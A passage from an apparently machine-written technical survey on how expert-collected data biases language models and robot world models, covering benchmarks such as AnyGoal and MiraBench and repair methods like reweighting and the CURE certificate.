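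Schmied and colleagues gave versions of Google's Gemma2 a slot-machine task with ten arms and a history in which one action appeared up to 100 times. A random policy had produced the history, so the repetition was no sign that the action was good. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, still chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, while the largest, with 27 billion, chose it 14% of the time. The researchers then trained the smallest model by reinforcement learning on its own reasoning and choices. When the action had appeared no more than ten times, training reduced how often the model chose it from 70% to 35%. When the action had appeared many times, the model still chose it often.

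Later studies found the problem in a wider range of models. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself removed the effect. Self-delusion alone is hard to square with this result, because a model that has learned its answer was wrong should stop treating that answer as evidence, just as a model that finds a frog in box 1 should stop believing the prize is there. Some of the effect probably comes from models imitating whatever the context contains.

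Being good at a problem does not reliably protect a model either. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solve each problem with and without wrong answers from earlier turns. The correlation between the two rates measures whether a model still does best on the problems it was good at, not how much accuracy it lost. After two wrong turns, the correlation was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1 but 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemma2 9B, it fell from 0.30 after two wrong turns to about zero after ten.

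None of these experiments varied what the writers of the training text knew, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from hidden knowledge, but they are relevant to the remedy. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tried to teach correction without reinforcement learning by inserting artificial errors into worked solutions, leaving those errors out of the loss, and training models on the corrections that followed. The models learned to fix the artificial errors but not their own, even though the artificial errors covered the same overall range, because their own errors depended on the context in ways the artificial ones didn't. Counterfactual teaching avoids this mismatch because the expert corrects actions the model has taken.

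## Robot world models trained on expert demonstrations

The model in the prize-or-frog game inferred too much from its own action, whereas a robot's world model can mistakenly give the action almost no weight. Such a model predicts what the camera will show next from a camera image and a proposed action, so a planner can compare many actions without moving a real arm. The training data comes mostly from skilled operators or scripted controllers doing a task properly, but the planner needs predictions for actions they would not have taken.

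### Predicting what usually comes next

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe the mistake with a short formula. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the real chance that action a leads from state s to state s′, and let π be the logging policy. If one disregards the actions, the log shows

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

The integral averages the results of all possible actions, weighted by how often the expert takes each one in state s. A world model should learn T. But in states where the expert nearly always takes the same action, T^π fits the log almost as well, even though it doesn't take the action as an input. If the state fully determines the expert's action and nothing is random, a model that ignores the action can reach zero error on every recording of that expert.

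Suppose an expert moves the gripper 10 pixels right on 98% of visits to a certain spot and 10 pixels left on the other 2%. A model that has learned only the average move predicts 9.6 pixels right, whichever of the two commands the planner proposes. If the camera shows everything the expert used to choose the move, the problem is poor overlap, as with the ball held near a line.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

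In Push-T, a standard test for robot learning, an agent moves around a flat surface and pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. Experts head for the block whenever they are away from it, so when the agent is far from the block in the log, it is mostly moving towards it. Nam and colleagues trained models on such data and tested them on Avoid-T, where the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. Avoid-T has the same physics as Push-T and needs only simple movement.

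A failure on Avoid-T would mean little if the test included positions or speeds missing from the training data. Nam and colleagues checked each factor separately, such as the agent's position, the block's angle and the action. The test values had to stay within the training range. At least 95% of them had to be within a set distance of the training average, adjusted for spread, where the limit was the distance that covers 99% of the training values. At least 95% also had to fall where the training data is denser than in its sparsest 1%. Every factor met these criteria. The researchers also combined the action and all the positions into one vector to estimate how much of each new task lies in regions that the training data covers.

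Despite these checks, the scenes themselves may be new, not just their pairing with actions. The agent and the block can each be in a familiar place and still form an unfamiliar scene. For a robot arm, the checks examined each joint angle separately, so whole poses may be new too.

The benchmark has eight such variants, built from four training tasks, with 400 episodes each. Five of the models work from camera images. LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns a compact representation of the image and predicts how that representation will change. The Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM) has the same basic design, but its training also requires that the action be recoverable from two successive representations. DINO-WM uses an image encoder pretrained by other researchers on a large image collection. DriftWorld and IRASim generate future images. Three other predictors receive the true positions and angles from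 the simulator instead of images.

The table gives the percentage of planning attempts that succeeded, first on the training task and then on the variant. The error column shows how many times larger the true-state predictors' error over five steps was on the variant than on the training task. Ranges cover the three true-state predictors.

| Training task and variant | New goal | Error, true state | Success, true state | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM |
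|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom → TR-Route | Follow a bent route instead of crossing between rooms | 0.01–1.0 | 99–100 → 100 | 89 → 81 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Push-T → Avoid-T | Reach a corner without touching the block | 1.2–1.3 | 89–93 → 99–100 | 85 → 27 | 85 → 85 | 74 → 11 |
| Insert-Peg → Avoid-Peg | Move the arm around the box, avoiding the peg | 0.1–1.5 | 71–74 → 81–92 | 27 → 28 | 70 → 74 | 35 → 37 |
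| Cube → Cube-Hop | Move and turn the gripper, leaving the cube alone | 0.1–30 | 21–30 → 58–95 | 31 → 7 | 73 → 75 | 60 → 89 |
| Push-T → Stack-T | Lay the block across the goal to form a plus | 70–476 | 89–93 → 54–71 | 85 → 46 | 85 → 32 | 74 → 41 |
| Push-T → Anti-goal | Push the block away from the goal | 13–52 | 89–93 → 76–81 | 85 → 57 | 85 → 51 | 74 → 42 |
| Insert-Peg → Extract-Peg | Pull the peg out and put it elsewhere | 4–54 | 71–74 → 17–25 | 27 → 6 | 70 → 24 | 35 → 11 |
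| Cube → Cube-Diagonal | Grip the cube by opposite edges | 0.6–1,026 | 21–30 → 11–19 | 31 → 27 | 73 → 52 | 60 → 55 |

The errors are averaged over 100 episodes for each of three random seeds. The planning scores mostly differ by multiples of two-thirds of a percentage point, which suggests 150 attempts per task.

### Why free movement transfers and pushing doesn't

With the true state supplied, planning stayed as good or improved in all four tasks without contact, but got worse in all four tasks that involved contact. In the contact tasks, the prediction error often rose by one to three orders of magnitude. These ratios are large partly because some of the original errors were tiny. In Stack-T, the largest increase was from 0.000005 to about 0.0024.

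Nam and colleagues' proposed explanation is the number of inputs each effect depends on. In open space, an agent's next position depends only on its current position and its action. If the blocks in the log lie in many places, experts have left each spot in many directions, so a model that ignores the block when predicting the agent's movement has all the examples it needs. But when the agent pushes the block, the block's next position depends on where the agent is, how the block lies and which way the agent moves. A new goal can require combinations of these that the log lacks.

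They also prove an error bound for the case where each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs, the log covers those inputs jointly, and the model has found the right dependence for each part. If the error on part k is at most ε_k over the logged values, the error on the whole state is at most √(Σ ε_k²), even when the full combination of inputs is new. Training on expert runs does not guarantee that the model finds the right dependence.

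The drop in the contact tasks probably has several causes. Cube-Diagonal involves a kind of grip that the training data lacks, so the model has to handle new contact physics as well as new pairings. Some variants may also be harder for any planner. The comparison doesn't include planning with the real simulator, which would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty alone, or training the same predictors on the variants' own data, which would show how much comes from missing examples.

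### A failure of vision in Avoid-T

Nam and colleagues use LeWM's failure on Avoid-T to introduce the problem, but their own control suggests that the failure had a different main cause. All three true-state predictors succeeded in 99–100% of attempts after training on the same expert runs. One of them has the same prediction network as LeWM, so that network could learn a reusable model of movement from these runs when it received positions instead of images.

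LeWM's prediction error rose by only 42% while its success rate fell from 85% to 27%. DriftWorld's error fell, yet its success rate dropped from 43% to zero. A generated image can show the agent in the wrong place without adding much to the average error. SMWM's success rate stayed at 85%, which suggests that a representation built to preserve the action's effects helps, although SMWM also received one past frame instead of LeWM's three. The two causes could still interact in LeWM, because a representation that mixes up the agent and the block might make it easier for the predictor to rely on the expert's habits.

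TR-Route shows that representation can matter even when the images are familiar. It changes only the agent's position, and the positions resemble those in training. LeWM's error barely changed, but its success rate fell by nearly nine percentage points. The planner chooses actions by comparing a predicted representation with the goal's, and distances between representations may not match distances in the room.

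### Testing the response to an action

To look for ignored actions directly, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of a fixed set of alternatives, and measured how far LeWM's internal representation moved:

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

Here φ is the representation, a is the recorded action and a′ is an alternative. In Push-T, the nine alternatives were standing still or moving in one of eight directions. Across the four training tasks, the score was lower in regions where the goal left the expert little choice, as expected from the formula for T^π.

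Nam and colleagues caution that a low score does not prove that a prediction is wrong. If the agent stands against a wall in TwoRoom, several commands have the same result, and a correct model should predict that. To check whether a model is right to predict the same result for different commands, one would have to try those commands in the simulator and compare the changes.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) tests whether a model ignores actions by shuffling them among the examples in a batch and dividing the model's resulting error by its error with the correct actions. If the ratio is below 1.1, the paper counts the actions as ignored. Both tests can miss a model that responds strongly to actions but in the wrong direction, as the ball model with the reversed sign did.

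### Success where the robot should fail

A robot that loosens its grip on an apple halfway to the crate should drop it, but a video model trained on successful runs may show the apple arriving safely. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this *optimism bias* in *MiraBench* and measure it in 12 model configurations. They kept the starting image of a recorded task and altered the action so that the attempt should fail, for example by weakening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. Some models received the altered motor commands and others a written description of the failure. An automated judge then assessed each generated video by a vote across seven late frames.

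| Model | Size or access | Action input | Ordinary tasks completed | Success predicted when the attempt should fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | 2B | Motor commands | 14% | 51% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 | 2B | Motor commands | 92% | 77% |
| DreamDojo | 14B | Motor commands | 18% | 87% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 | 14B | Motor commands | 92% | 87% |
| Cosmos-GR1 | 2B | Motor commands | 68% | 83% |
| Cosmos-GR1 | 14B | Motor commands | 54% | 85% |
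| Cosmos-GR1 | 14B | Text | 76% | 69% |
| Wan 2.1 | 14B | Text | 58% | 13% |
| Wan 2.2 | 5B | Text | 92% | 44% |
| Happy Horse | Closed | Text | 96% | 44% |
| WanX | Closed | Text | 70% | 54% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Closed | Text | 100% | 64% |

The rates in the last column are consistent with 39 test cases for every model except one, which appears to have 40. A rate near 50% therefore has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Human raters made 16,704 judgements on 906 videos, but the study used these to validate its automated judges, which agreed with people more than 85% of the time.

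The smaller DreamDojo model is the clearest case of expert data making a model predict more false successes. Further training on mostly successful runs of the GR-1 humanoid robot raised its completion of ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but also raised its false successes from 20 of 39 to 30 of 39. The larger model predicted 34 false successes both before and after the same training.

Other comparisons are less reliable. Wan 2.1 has the lowest rate of false success, but in a pilot study raters found only 6.9% of its videos of failing actions physically plausible, so it may have been bad at showing a recognisable success. The untuned DreamDojo models supposedly predict success more often when the attempt should fail than when it should succeed, but the two rates come from different judges and tests, so their levels aren't comparable. The pilot study doesn't help much, because Happy Horse's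 bias rate is reported as 62.1% in its text but 35.7% in its table.

Some of the written instructions also undermine the test. One describes an awkward grasp followed by the robot placing the apple in the crate, and another describes the hand overshooting the object and correcting itself before grasping. A model that shows success in these cases may be following its instructions. For the motor commands, Yang and colleagues assume, based on the physics, that the altered commands would fail, and did not run each one on a robot.

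In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded actions inside a video world model and compared its predictions with what a real robot arm did. The tasks were stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. The researchers judged 50 clips in which the robot handled an object. In 20 of these, the real attempt had failed.

| World model tuned on | Predicted success in the 20 real failures | Predicted failure in the 30 real successes |
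|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 11 | 2 |
| Expert runs and the robot's own runs, including failures | 1 | 4 |

The fall from 11 to 1 is large even for so few clips. The failures may not be the only cause, because the robot's own runs also gave the model more data on the movements that the clips tested. Adding the same number of successful runs would separate the two effects. Guo and colleagues used the improved model to generate practice runs for the robot's policy. The policy's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points in all, 11.6 of which came from the generated runs.

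Two kinds of selection can lead a world model to predict success falsely. Experts rarely loosen their grip at the wrong moment, so the log has few examples of what happens when they do, a problem called poor overlap. People who prepare robot data also delete failed attempts. Suppose operators try a loose grip 100 times and the object stays in the hand 30 times. If the other 70 recordings are deleted, every loose grip in the training data succeeds, and the model learns that a loose grip always works. This happens even though the action varied and the scene was fully visible, because the recordings were selected by outcome. A policy that copies actions can do without the failures, and Guo and colleagues trained theirs only on successful runs, but the world model needs them.

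### Sampling differently and collecting more

Hansen and Wang argue that most world-model errors come from gaps in data coverage. They built a 427-hour video dataset from 210 simulated tasks and trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks. Long Atari games dominate the frames, while short manipulation tasks contribute very few. Their *coverage-aware sampling* samples each task equally often, rather than each frame.

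After the image encoder and the part that predicts movement were each trained for 30,000 more steps with tasks sampled equally, the shuffle ratio rose by 0.29 and the predicted videos improved by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image accuracy. The extra training alone doesn't explain the rise in the ratio, which was just 0.02 when only the encoder used equal sampling. But sampling tasks equally doesn't change the mix of actions within each situation, so the model still has no examples of what follows a move that the expert never made.

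Hansen and Wang recorded 50 runs of each of ten tasks that were new to the world model, using several collection methods. In the curiosity method, the world model simulates candidate runs, and the robot executes the one that scores highest on a measure of the model's unreliability. The planning score ranges from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

| Data for tuning | Shuffle ratio | Planning score |
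|---|---|---|
| None (after coverage-aware sampling) | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Robot does nothing | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Each planning score averages only three attempts at each of the ten tasks, so the smaller differences may be noise. Random actions raised the shuffle ratio as much as curiosity did but gave a lower planning score, presumably because they seldom reach the situations that matter, as in Key2Door. Expert data did as well as human play.

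The row in which the robot does nothing shows that the shuffle test can be misleading. Recordings of an idle robot contain no information about what other actions do, yet tuning on them raised the ratio from 1.29 to 1.55 while the planning score fell. The ratio probably rose because the model got better at predicting the scenery, which lowers the error with the correct actions, the number the test divides by.

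Vision accounted for much of the difficulty on the new tasks. When Hansen and Wang tuned only the movement predictor on random actions, the predicted videos were 11.29 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. When they tuned the image encoder as well, the videos were 2.66 decibels better than that baseline. Unfamiliar images and missing actions can both be described as coverage problems, but fixing the first requires new images, while fixing the second requires new actions in familiar scenes. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

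### Borrowed actions and contaminated action codes

For some tasks, engineers can work out the result of an untried action without trying it. Wang, Gao and Shen (2026), in *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models*, do this for robots that drive towards a place shown in a goal image. They take action sequences from other recordings and pair them with the current image, so that the model trains on many alternatives for each scene. Nobody knows what the camera would have shown on those routes, so the model predicts how closely each one approaches the goal. The training label is

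label = −log(distance + ε)

where the distance is between the position a borrowed sequence would reach and the position the real one reached, and ε is a small constant.

This breaks the correlation between scene and action, but the new information comes from geometry. Driving two metres forward changes position in the same way in any open space. The label doesn't account for walls, so a borrowed route that goes through a wall towards the goal would still get a high value. But there is no equally simple formula for what happens to an apple when a hand loosens its grip.

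A different problem arises when nobody recorded the actions. Videos of people using their hands are plentiful but have no motor commands, so some world models, including DreamDojo, train first on *latent actions*, which are codes that another network infers by comparing successive frames. That network learns by reconstructing the second frame from the first frame and the code. Anything that helps reconstruction can enter the code, including camera movement and background.

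In *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested DreamDojo's codes by giving the network the same frame twice. Nothing happens between identical frames, so the code should be close to zero, but its median size was 0.527. They retrained the network to give more weight to the robot or hand and the objects it handles, to assign similar codes to similar actions in different scenes, and to keep the code small when nothing changes. The median fell to 0.043. They then retrained the world models on the new codes and adapted them to real robot commands. The table gives the distance in pixels between the movement in the generated video and the correct movement.

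| Command | DreamDojo 2B | With cleaned codes | DreamDojo 14B | With cleaned codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded with the scene | 12.63 | 8.24 | 11.11 | 7.73 |
| Zero (the robot should stay still) | 10.71 | 5.03 | 9.36 | 2.18 |
| Taken from another video | 24.36 | 22.55 | 24.82 | 21.11 |

Wei and colleagues attribute the problem to how the codes were learned, and the improvement supports this explanation. The expert's choice of actions may still contribute to the part of the problem that remains. For instance, demonstrators seldom freeze mid-task, so a zero command is also rare in the data. The gain was smallest when the command came from another video, at 7% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. That test is the closest of the three to what a planner does when it tries an action the expert didn't choose.

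## Testing the repairs at known levels of bias: kick2c and Language-Table

In most robot recordings, nobody knows how often the operators departed from their usual action, so it is hard to tell how much bias a repair can handle. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) set that frequency themselves. Their logging policy has a default action for the common case and takes other actions in 25%, 5% or 0.5% of the clips. The test scenes require those other actions, and a planner that always chose the default did about as badly there as one that chose at random.

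In kick2c, the planner kicks a simulated ball towards a goal line while a gust that varies by scene pushes the ball sideways. The default is the usual kick for the most common gust. Two other tasks use a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm pushes a block onto a goal spot, and a small change in the push can change the result abruptly. In the other, the arm reaches for a point with no block in the way, so little can go wrong and the task serves as a control. In Language-Table, a robot pushes a block across a tabletop towards a target, in simulation and on real video. A recorded video can't show what a different push would have done, so a separate model scored the untaken actions there, and the real-video results are only as good as that model.

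The world model is a video generator with 28 million parameters. The planner generates videos for each candidate action from a clip's opening frames and favours the action with the best predicted result. It chooses one action for the whole clip, which avoids the difficulty in the bear tasks, where later actions depended on observations the model skipped. Kim and colleagues scale regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average.

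The model sees the scene that the logging policy responded to, so these experiments test poor overlap. They don't test confounding.

### A debiased training loss

The same team had described its reweighting method in June. Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, start from a weakness of ordinary reweighting, which divides by an estimated propensity. When the propensity is tiny, a small error in it becomes a large error in the weight. Their method, ADIGen, fits the weight α directly by minimising

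average over the log of [ α(x, a)² − 2 · (average of α(x, a′) over the target policy's actions a′) ]

In a given situation, an action with propensity p under the logging policy and probability q under the target policy contributes p·α² − 2q·α, which is lowest at α = q/p. For treated mild patients in the invented hospital, with "treat everyone" as the target policy, p is 0.1 and q is 1, so α is 10, the same weight as before.

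If the logging policy never took the action, p is 0 and only −2q·α remains. This term keeps falling as α grows, so no finite weight minimises it. The November experiments cap every weight at M, which keeps training stable, but a weight has no effect when there are no clips of the action to apply it to.

A longer log doesn't help either. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose that 60% of the time the bad policy chooses actions that never appear in the log, and earns −1 whenever it does. More examples of other actions add no data on these, so reweighting in effect counts their reward as 0, the best possible. The bad policy's estimate is then also −0.1.

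ADIGen's loss also uses a preliminary model of the outcomes. The final model trains on the outcomes this preliminary model predicts for the target policy's actions, plus a weighted correction for the differences between predicted and real outcomes in the log. *DoubleGen* (Luedtke and Fukumizu, 2025) introduced this kind of loss for generative models with two possible actions, and ADIGen extends it to many or continuous actions.

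Statisticians call such a method *doubly robust*, and the hospital example shows why. Suppose the preliminary model wrongly predicts a recovery rate of 0.45 for every treated patient, but the weights are right. Among the 50 treated mild patients, the model predicts 22.5 recoveries, but 45 recovered. Multiplying the surplus of 22.5 by the weight of 10 adds 225. Among the 450 treated severe patients, the model predicts 202.5 recoveries, but 180 recovered. Multiplying the shortfall of 22.5 by the weight of 1/0.9 subtracts 25. The net correction of 200 per 1,000 patients raises the estimate from 0.45 to the correct 0.65. If the preliminary model is right instead, there is no surplus or shortfall to weight, so the estimate is 0.65 even with wrong weights. In general, this part of the final model's error depends on the product of the two components' errors, so it is small if either component is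 accurate.

The proof assumes overlap. When a scene contains several objects, Kim and colleagues' June paper requires overlap for every relevant combination of actions on them. Three blocks with ten possible pushes each give 1,000 combinations to cover.

### From a bound on regret to a certificate

To decide when to trust a model, Kim and colleagues start from a bound on the regret of a planner π:

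regret ≤ ε · ‖α\* − α_π‖ + E[ û(best action) − û(planner's choice) ]

Here û is the utility that the world model predicts, and ε is the typical size of its error when it compares actions. An error that is the same for every action in a scene doesn't count, because a model that overrates all pushes equally still ranks them correctly. Reweighting would use the weights α_π for the planner and α\* for the best possible policy. The double bars denote the root mean square over the log.

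The first term multiplies the model's error by a measure of how poorly the log covers the two policies where they differ. If each policy always takes a single action, and the log contains those actions with propensities p and q, the measure is √(1/p + 1/q), which grows without limit as either action becomes rare. The second term is the predicted utility that the planner gives up. It can't be positive for a planner that always takes the action with the highest prediction, but it can be for the planner used here, which favours actions that are common in the log.

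Nobody knows the best policy, so the *certificate* replaces it with each fixed action b in turn:

Cert_b = E[ û(planner's choice) − û(b) ] − ε̂ · ‖α̂_b − α̂_π‖

The hats mark estimates. The first part is the planner's predicted advantage over always taking b, and the second is how much of that advantage could be due to model error and limited data. A model passes if every certificate is above −τ, where τ is a small tolerance.

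In an invented example, utility ranges from 0 to 1 and ε̂ is 0.05. The planner always takes action A, which makes up half the logged actions. Action B has a propensity of 0.25, so the penalty is 0.05 × √(2 + 4) = 0.12. If the model predicts that A beats B by 0.2, the certificate is +0.08. Action C has a propensity of 0.001, so the penalty is 0.05 × √(2 + 1,000) = 1.58. No predicted advantage can exceed 1, so the comparison with C always fails.

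A pass means only that no fixed action is likely to beat the planner by more than τ. In kick2c, where the right kick depends on the gust, that could be an easy standard to meet. Kim and colleagues also calculate a certificate for each scene, which is more demanding, but it skips actions whose weight exceeds the cap and so can't rule out that one of them would have been better. The error estimate has a similar gap because it comes from validation clips that the same logging policy produced, so it is an extrapolation for any action that policy never took.

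### Counting the missing clips

The full procedure, CURE, tests three versions of the world model: one trained ordinarily, one trained with the debiased loss, and a *retargeted* one trained further with weights for the planner's own actions. If none passes, CURE collects new clips, retrains and tests again. If several pass, it keeps the one with the largest margin. It generates extra videos only for well-covered actions whose predicted results are too close to tell apart.

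The rule for new clips follows from the cap. With a target policy that chooses evenly among K actions, the weight of an action is 1/K divided by its propensity. This exceeds the cap M when the propensity is below 1/(K·M), so in a log of n clips

missing clips = n · (1/(K·M) − propensity), or 0 if that is negative

Suppose a log has 10,000 clips, there are 10 actions and the cap is 20. Each action needs 10,000/(10 × 20) = 50 clips. An action with 10 clips is 40 short, one with none is 50 short, and one with 50 or more has enough. If the budget is too small to fill every gap, CURE divides it in proportion to the size of the gaps. The propensity depends on the scene, so a kick that is common in calm weather still counts as missing for a gust in which nobody tried it.

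The same invented log illustrates the three levels of bias. If the nine unusual actions share the departures equally, each has about 278 clips when departures make up 25% of the log, 56 at 5%, and five or six at 0.5%.

### What each repair achieved

In simulated Language-Table, all three versions of the model had almost no regret when 25% of the clips departed from the default. At 5%, the debiased loss cut regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and retargeting cut it further to 0.14. At 0.5%, all three had regret of 0.72 or 0.73. Adding 300 clips where coverage was missing reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29.

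Kim and colleagues also spent the same budget of 300 clips in other ways:

| How the 300 clips were chosen | Regret afterwards |
|---|---|
| Where coverage is missing (CURE) | 0.29–0.30 |
| Evenly over all actions | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranks best in each scene | 0.34 |
| Where the model is most uncertain | 0.38 |
| By the original logging policy | 0.38 |
| By the planner, which stays close to that policy | 0.41 |

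Regret fell by almost half with 300 clips from the original logging policy, which is surprising because, at a departure rate of 0.5%, those clips should include only one or two unusual actions. Retraining or the new scenes may explain much of that fall, in which case the benefit of choosing the right actions is closer to the difference between 0.38 and 0.29. Collecting evenly did nearly as well as CURE because almost every action needs data at this level of bias. When one budget covered all three levels, splitting it evenly took 900 clips to reach the regret that CURE reached with 600.

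The averages over four tasks (kick2c, both versions of Language-Table and the block-pushing arm) are less favourable to reweighting:

| Repair | 0.5% departures | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Debiased loss alone | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More generated videos per action alone | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| New clips alone (collected only at 0.5%) | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Pessimistic scoring with ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
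| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

On its own, the debiased loss barely changed average regret at 5% and raised it at 25%, though its results varied widely. In the block-pushing task, it raised regret at both levels. Kim and colleagues explain that weights can add noise while removing little bias. In the invented log with 5% departures, the 500 unusual clips would carry 90% of the total weight, so a weighted average of all 10,000 clips would be about as precise as an unweighted average of 620. CURE avoids some of this harm by checking the models on validation data, and it kept the ordinary model for block pushing.

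Reweighting helped even at 0.5% departures, lowering regret by 0.23 in kick2c and by 0.13 on real Language-Table video. A ball's path changes smoothly with the kick, so a few unusual kicks may be enough to teach the model about many others, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

More computation helped only where the log had coverage. In simulated Language-Table at 5%, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut the retargeted model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18. At 0.5%, the ordinary model's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77. Generating more videos averages out random variation between them but doesn't correct an error they all share.

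The closest competing method trains ten world models and scores each action pessimistically, using a low estimate of its utility. It used four generated videos per action, while CURE used up to 16. When CURE was also limited to four, its regret was 0.19 at 5% and 0.121 at 25%, compared with 0.24 and 0.127 for the competing method. Most of CURE's advantage at the highest level therefore came from the extra videos. The two methods could be combined, because pessimistic scoring changes how the planner chooses actions, not the model or its data.

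### Sharp videos and poor decisions

In one example with an arm and no blocks, the ordinary model generated a sharp video of the arm's tip reaching its target, but the real arm missed. After CURE, the video was blurred and showed a faint second copy of the arm, but the planner picked the best available action.

Among decisions made by the same trained model in simulated Language-Table, regret had almost no rank correlation (−0.03) with PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel measure of how closely a generated video matches the real one. Regret's rank correlation with the certificate was −0.40, so decisions with higher certificates tended to have lower regret. Across all models, the correlation with the certificate was −0.67, but part of that reflects the level of bias, which affects both the certificate and the regret.

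The 22% of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. An equal share chosen for the highest PSNR had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. Selecting by PSNR was therefore worse than not selecting at all. The certificate passed 4% of decisions at the 0.5% level, 25% at the 5% level and 37% at the 25% level.

Comparisons of whole models showed the same pattern. The ordinary model scored 22 on the Fréchet Video Distance, where lower means more realistic, and CURE's model scored 80, but the ordinary model's regret was 3.1 times as high. Most of the logged actions in the test videos were the default, so the score mainly measured how well a model predicted the action the planner least needed to know about.

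The certificate also worked with CogVideoX-2B, a much larger pretrained video generator. Decisions that passed had a regret of 0.016, compared with 0.245 for the others.

### Rewarding an agent for finding its model's errors

An earlier approach trains the agent itself to find the missing data. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) uses a small grid world in which an agent must eat to stay alive and can collect keys that open chests. In two of the three maps, the agent usually has a key by the time it reaches the food. Squares without food also sometimes appear to have it. A model of the game therefore predicts health best from the combination of food and a key, although the key has no effect on health. To expose the mistake, the agent must use up its key on a chest and then eat.

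Volodin and colleagues fit a causal model to random play, then train an agent to prove that model wrong. They add the agent's experience to the data, refit the model and repeat. One version of the agent's reward is the model's prediction error. Another rewards the agent for making a supposed cause high while its supposed effect stays low. A third rewards it for setting one variable to a chosen value while changing little else.

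In the two difficult maps, random play and play for the game's own reward almost never led to the correct causal model. The new rewards led to it more often. Prediction error worked best in the map used to compare all three new rewards, because the other two help only if the method picks the right link or variable to test. In the third map, where everything is placed at random, random play was enough. The experiments tested whether the causal model was correct, but not whether the agent then played better.

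This agent has to learn a whole sequence of moves to reach the informative situation, much as an agent in Key2Door would have to learn to reach the door without the key. CURE's task is easier because it picks a scene from a pool and executes one action there. CURE's count of missing clips also doesn't depend on the model's errors or uncertainty, which can be misleading. Hansen and Wang, for instance, found that all three of their measures of a model's unreliability rose whenever a scene contained a lot of movement, so they had to divide each measure by the amount of movement before using it to guide data collection.

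### When trying an action is expensive or dangerous

CURE collects clips of a rare action when the model predicts that the planner's choice is better but the log has too little data to confirm it. It therefore deliberately executes actions that the model rates as worse. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a road or a hospital ward the model may well be right, and the action could hurt someone. Doctors would not send asthmatic patients with pneumonia home to fill a gap in the records.

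Where some experimentation is acceptable, a designer can limit the losses it causes. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses the log for well-covered actions and tries only the others. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) requires the exploring policy to achieve nearly as much reward as the one already in use. It shows that the common practice of mixing in some random actions meets this requirement but yields less information than a better-designed policy could. The best design also depends on what the data is for. According to *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026), favouring high-reward actions makes estimates less noisy but may miss actions that a future policy would take.

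If nobody can try the action, one can restrict the planner instead. Sachdeva and colleagues compared forbidding untried actions, guessing their rewards from similar cases, and allowing only policies that rarely choose them. They found the last option particularly effective, though it loses any benefit an untried action might have had.

When a strict rule determines who is treated, it is sometimes possible to compare people just above and below its cut-off. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose severity score is above 50 and nobody below it. Patients at 49 and 51 are nearly alike, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the treatment's effect near the cut-off. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) apply this idea in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* to the online marketplace Mercari, which used a fixed rule to decide which customers received a coupon.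 They predicted that offering it to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. The log supports this kind of estimate only for customers near the boundary, and extending it to everyone requires assuming that the coupon has the same average effect on all of them.

### A certificate for the wrong treatment

CURE assumes that the scene contains everything relevant that the logging policy used. The certificate can't check this, because the predictions, the weights and the estimated error all come from the same log.

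Without the severity column, the invented hospital's data would pass easily. Half the patients received treatment, so both actions have good coverage. The model's predictions of 0.45 and 0.75 again match the validation patients, so the estimated error is zero. The certificate for a planner that treats no one, compared with "treat everyone", is 0.75 − 0.45 − 0 = +0.30, which supports stopping a treatment that helps.

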